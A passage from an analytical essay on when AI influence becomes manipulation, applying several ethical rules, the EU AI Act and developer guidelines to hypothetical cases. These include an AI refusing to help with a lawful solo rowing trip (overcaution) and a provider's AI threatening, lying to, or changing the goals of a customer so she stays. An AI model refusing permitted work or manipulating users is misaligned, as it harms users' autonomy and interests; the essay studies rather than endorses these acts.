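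### The verdicts on Ana's six cases

The table assumes that Ana may leave without a penalty under her original contract and that the provider answers to nobody.

| Case | No threats | No loss | Inform only | Checked power | Own good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Force | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2. Threat | no | no | no | no | no |
| 3. Offer | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4. Deception | yes | no | no | no | no |
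| 5. Change of goals | yes | depends on the goals used | no | no | depends on what is good for her |
| 6. Persuasion | yes | yes | only if it would have told her either way | yes | yes |

Most people would allow the offer and the true warning and forbid the other four acts. The no-loss rule gives this result if we use Ana's old goals. The checked-power rule does too, but only because nobody can hold this provider accountable. It also forbids being in the provider's position, so a provider that only made offers and gave true warnings would still break the rule if it could do the other four things with impunity.

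The inform-only entry for case 6 depends on the AI's reason for speaking. The AI mentions the rival's hidden cost because it wants to keep Ana as a customer. It complies with the rule only if it would also have told her about a hidden advantage of the rival. An inspector could test this with simulated customers, some considering a rival with a hidden cost and others a rival with a hidden discount.

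A loosely worded own-good rule is more dangerous than its column shows. In case 6 the rival really is worth only 5, so staying is better for Ana, and the rule would let the AI lock her account, threaten her or lie to her to make her stay. London and Heidari's third condition prevents this, because the AI can tell her about the cost instead.

### Arguing someone out of a false belief

Omar believes the moon landings were faked. He mentions it while planning a trip to a space museum, and his assistant tries to change his mind.

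Under the no-threats rule, the assistant may use any argument, including one that relies on a forged photograph. The own-good rule might also allow the forgery if a true belief is good for Omar and honest evidence has failed. More oddly, under the no-loss rule the assistant should sometimes leave Omar in error. Suppose he would value knowing the truth at 3 points, but learning it would lose him his friends on a forum for people who share his belief, and he values those friendships at 5. The rule then favors leaving him in error if he endorses both goals with those weights.

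Under the inform-only rule, the assistant may present the evidence and correct misunderstandings, but must stop once Omar understands the evidence and still disagrees. A practical reason for some limit is that, in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the more persuasive versions of an AI tended to be less accurate. An assistant that prioritized convincing Omar might therefore replace one false belief with several others.

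Still, we don't usually object when a friend openly tries to change our minds with good arguments, and a strict ban on aiming at conclusions would forbid that. On Renzo's 2025 account of manipulation, the friend does nothing wrong, because he helps us respond well to reasons. Omar's assistant can do the same if it argues honestly, is open about its aim, and drops the subject when he asks.

Another problem with the checked-power rule is that someone has to decide which beliefs the assistant will argue against. Denial of the moon landings is an easy case. But if the developer decided that a disputed view about taxes was false, its assistant would argue one side of a political question with everyone who held that view.

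### Pressing someone who asked for help

In the morning, Rosa asks her assistant to help her stop smoking and not to let her give in that night. By her morning goals, an evening without a cigarette scores 10 and an evening with one scores 3. By nine o'clock she wants to smoke, and the scores have changed to 5 without a cigarette and 8 with one. If the assistant talks her out of smoking, she gains 7 points by her morning goals and loses 3 by her evening goals.

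London and Heidari would use Rosa's morning goals, because they distinguish a person's considered values from a passing preference. They accept software that someone installs before going out drinking to stop herself sending messages she will regret, because she sets it up herself, it targets specific behaviour that she can foresee, and the restriction is limited in length and extent. Rosa's request meets these conditions as long as the assistant sticks to cigarettes. It would no longer meet them if the assistant began to manage her diet and friendships because those affect her smoking.

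Rosa's consent also matters to the other rules. The inform-only rule forbids the assistant from trying to steer her decision. But she asked it to do that, so the rule needs an exception for aims that people set for themselves. The own-good rule might let the assistant press her even if she had never asked.

Suppose Rosa also gives the assistant £50 and tells it to give the money away if she smokes. At nine o'clock it reminds her of the arrangement. The reminder is conditional, and losing the money would leave her worse off than smoking without a penalty. On a moral baseline the reminder isn't a threat, because she authorised the loss and is no longer entitled to smoke and keep the money. On Nozick's rule, which uses whichever baseline the person prefers, whether it is a threat depends on the time of day, because Rosa wants the penalty in the morning but not in the evening. A no-threats rule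 that ignored consent would forbid one of the more useful things the assistant can do for her.

It is harder to decide when she may withdraw her consent. If she can cancel the arrangement at nine o'clock, it fails just when she needs it, but if she can never cancel it, the assistant has unchecked power over her. A reasonable compromise is a delay that she chooses herself. For example, a cancellation could take effect the next morning, when she can consider it without the craving.

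On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a different arrangement for AI agents that shop for people, as part of a Digital Fairness Act. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that, under Article 26, a consumer first using an agent would have to choose whether to confirm every contract it proposes, only contracts that meet criteria she sets, such as a maximum price, or none at all. She could change this choice at any time. That suits shopping, where a change of mind usually deserves respect, but it would suit Rosa less well because she wanted protection from her own change of mind at nine o'clock.

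The same article limits what advance consent covers. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm the purchase. Suppose Rosa lets her assistant buy whatever helps her quit smoking, and a maker of nicotine gum pays the assistant's provider for each sale. Her general permission would not cover the gum. A similar limit seems right outside shopping, because people's consent to influence depends partly on what they think it is for. Ticking a box that allows "personalised conversation" would not mean that Ana had agreed to months of talk meant to stop her from leaving.

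### Refusing to help with a lawful plan

Sam wants to row alone across a cold strait in November. The trip is legal and endangers only him. He asks an AI assistant to plan a route around the tides, and it refuses. Suppose the trip is worth 10 to him with the assistant's route and 8 with one he works out himself, and staying home is worth 5.

A flat refusal isn't a threat, because the assistant sets no condition and doesn't tell Sam that it will do anything if he goes ahead. Whether "I will help only if you take a guide" is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline. It is an offer compared with no help at all, but compared with the help that the assistant normally gives, or that Sam has paid for, it is a threat to withhold something, like the dealer's refusal to sell the addict his usual dose. London and Heidari count such cases as coercion when one party uses the other's dependence. In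 their example, an older man accepts a monitoring system because a relative would otherwise stop helping him with things he values.

Whether the refusal is a constraint also depends on what it is compared with. If Sam had no assistant, he would plan his own route and score 8. He can still do that, so the assistant hasn't obstructed him, even though he does 2 points worse than with its help. But suppose that people have relied on assistants for so long that nobody publishes tide tables any more, and a route he works out himself is worth only 2. The refusal then keeps him at home, which scores 5. When people rely on assistants this heavily, a refusal can close off a plan almost as effectively as a law. Switching off this one assistant wouldn't restore the tables, so the refusal still doesn't count as obstruction, but only because the baseline has moved. London and Heidari point out that once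 people rely on an AI for something essential to their plans, the reliance itself makes the stakes high.

A refusal that is neither a threat nor a constraint can still influence Sam, because he may take it as a sign that the trip is illegal or more dangerous than he thought. The assistant deceives him if it says that it can't calculate tides when it can, or if it deliberately gives him a poor route while pretending to do its best. The assistant's aim also matters. An assistant that declines to take part in something it considers reckless is like a guide who turns down a job, but if it refuses so that Sam will give up, it is trying to control his decision by withholding help.

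The no-threats rule allows the flat refusal. The no-loss rule allows it only if the baseline is a world without the assistant. The inform-only rule allows it if the assistant isn't trying to change Sam's mind. Under the own-good rule, the assistant might refuse in order to save Sam's life, but London and Heidari's second condition fails if he knows the risks and has thought about them. Only the checked-power rule covers more than Sam's own conversation. One cautious assistant among many does him little harm, but if the few companies that everyone depends on all refuse to help with the same lawful plans and allow no appeal, they decide what people can practically do.

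A refusal is easiest to defend when the assistant is open about it and Sam can get comparable help elsewhere, because he can then still decide for himself whether to go ahead with his plan.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The first draft covered only subliminal techniques, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts, and the European Parliament's amendments widened it. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, first published that same month, divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

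1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

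The third condition separates manipulation from persuasion. The AI must impair Ana's ability to make an informed decision, as well as change what she decides. The Commission takes this ability to require an understanding of her options, their risks and benefits, and the AI's possible effects on her. The true warning in case 6 makes her stay when she would have switched, but it doesn't meet the condition because it improves her understanding. The lie in case 4 does, because it damages her understanding. The threat in case 2 leaves her knowing exactly what she faces, so this ban probably doesn't cover it.

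The fourth condition then excludes most of the remaining cases. Ana misses out on a better internet contract because of the lie, which is unlikely to count as significant harm. Consumer law already forbids misleading practices likely to change an average consumer's decision, whether or not the harm is significant, so the provider's lie would still be illegal. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would keep that prohibition and add a ban on "dark patterns". Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes these as online designs that deceive or manipulate consumers or distort their economic behaviour.

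The Commission gives an example very like Rosa's, in which a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It places the chatbot outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. It doesn't mention whether the users agreed to the techniques, so the example comes close to the own-good rule. The Commission does rely on consent in another example, where a program that teaches a language by subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it is open about them and users freely agree.

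The chatbot is hard to reconcile with the Commission's explanation that the ban protects people's autonomy and stops AI from reducing them to "mere tools". Someone may object to a hidden influence even if it leaves them healthier. However, the penalties are a reason to keep the ban narrow, since a company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

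The law's ban on manipulation can apply even if no human intended the system to manipulate anyone. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate them highly. If the behaviour is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions, the ban does not apply. This resembles the view that designers' carelessness can amount to manipulation.

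The ban comes closest to the philosophical definitions on which manipulation damages a person's judgment, but it adds a high threshold of harm. The Act itself doesn't define manipulative techniques or significant harm. The Commission explains manipulative techniques as ones that undermine "individual autonomy", but doesn't define autonomy. Prunkl found that several earlier policy documents didn't define it either. The Commission explains harm in terms of health and of financial and economic interests, not a person's own goals. If the AI in case 5 changed what Ana cares about without hurting her health or her finances, she would have no claim under this article, no matter how much she would have objected beforehand.

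### The developers' own rules

Anthropic and OpenAI also write rules for their own models. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass people's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. These rules combine the definition of manipulation as bypassing reason with the definition of it as hidden influence. Anthropic also accepts people's reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection, which is close to the no-loss rule. When a lawful activity endangers only the user, Anthropic wants Claude to generally favour the user's autonomy over their welfare, so Claude should give Sam his route.

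Anthropic leaves open what it means to bypass someone's rational agency, and the philosophical accounts had trouble with the same question. The disclosure check also depends on what the model itself is uncomfortable disclosing. Byrnes worries that an AI skilled at influence might come to regard its methods as ordinary good advice, and such an AI would disclose them without discomfort.

OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 comes closest to the inform-only rule. It forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis or refusing to discuss controversial topics. It thus recognises that withholding help can be a form of influence, but it doesn't define psychological manipulation. The ban also doesn't settle what should happen when a business supplies the agenda, as Ana's provider does.

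Both documents have the same weakness by the checked-power rule, because each company writes, interprets and can change its own rules. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the ban can complain to a national authority.

### Small effects on many people

Suppose the provider has 10 million customers with Ana's goals, and its AI makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to stay. The average loss is 0.04 points, too little for anyone to notice or complain about. Yet 100,000 people who would have switched stay, and each loses 4 points.

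Rules about individual harm deal badly with slight influence on many people. The Commission considers the number of people affected when it assesses whether harm is significant, but it also says that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in every case. On that reading, a slight influence on millions of people falls outside the ban. The Act's 29th recital, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes harms that accumulate over time, so small effects on one person can be added together, but it is less clear that small effects on different people can be.

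An AI's influence can matter even when it harms no individual. If 5.05 million people favour one candidate and 4.95 million the other, an assistant can reverse the election result by moving 100,000 voters, or 1 in 100, from the first candidate to the second. No voter loses an option, and the assistant might tell each of them only carefully selected truths. London and Heidari treat control over what a platform shows its users during a campaign as a form of domination. In their view, the main objection concerns whether the influence is legitimate, not who benefits from it.

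The inform-only rule forbids an assistant from aiming at a result, which helps if the assistant prefers one outcome. But the rule doesn't help if training has made the assistant lean slightly one way without any aim, so that it gives everybody the same slanted answer. A single assistant's errors don't cancel out, as errors partly do when people get their information from many sources.

The checked-power rule deals best with influence on this scale, because it applies to whoever controls the assistant, even when no individual has been injured. The check would have to come from someone who can see many conversations at once, since Ana can see only her own. The provider can measure its AI's effect by comparing customers who talked to it with customers who didn't, and a regulator could require it to hand over the results.
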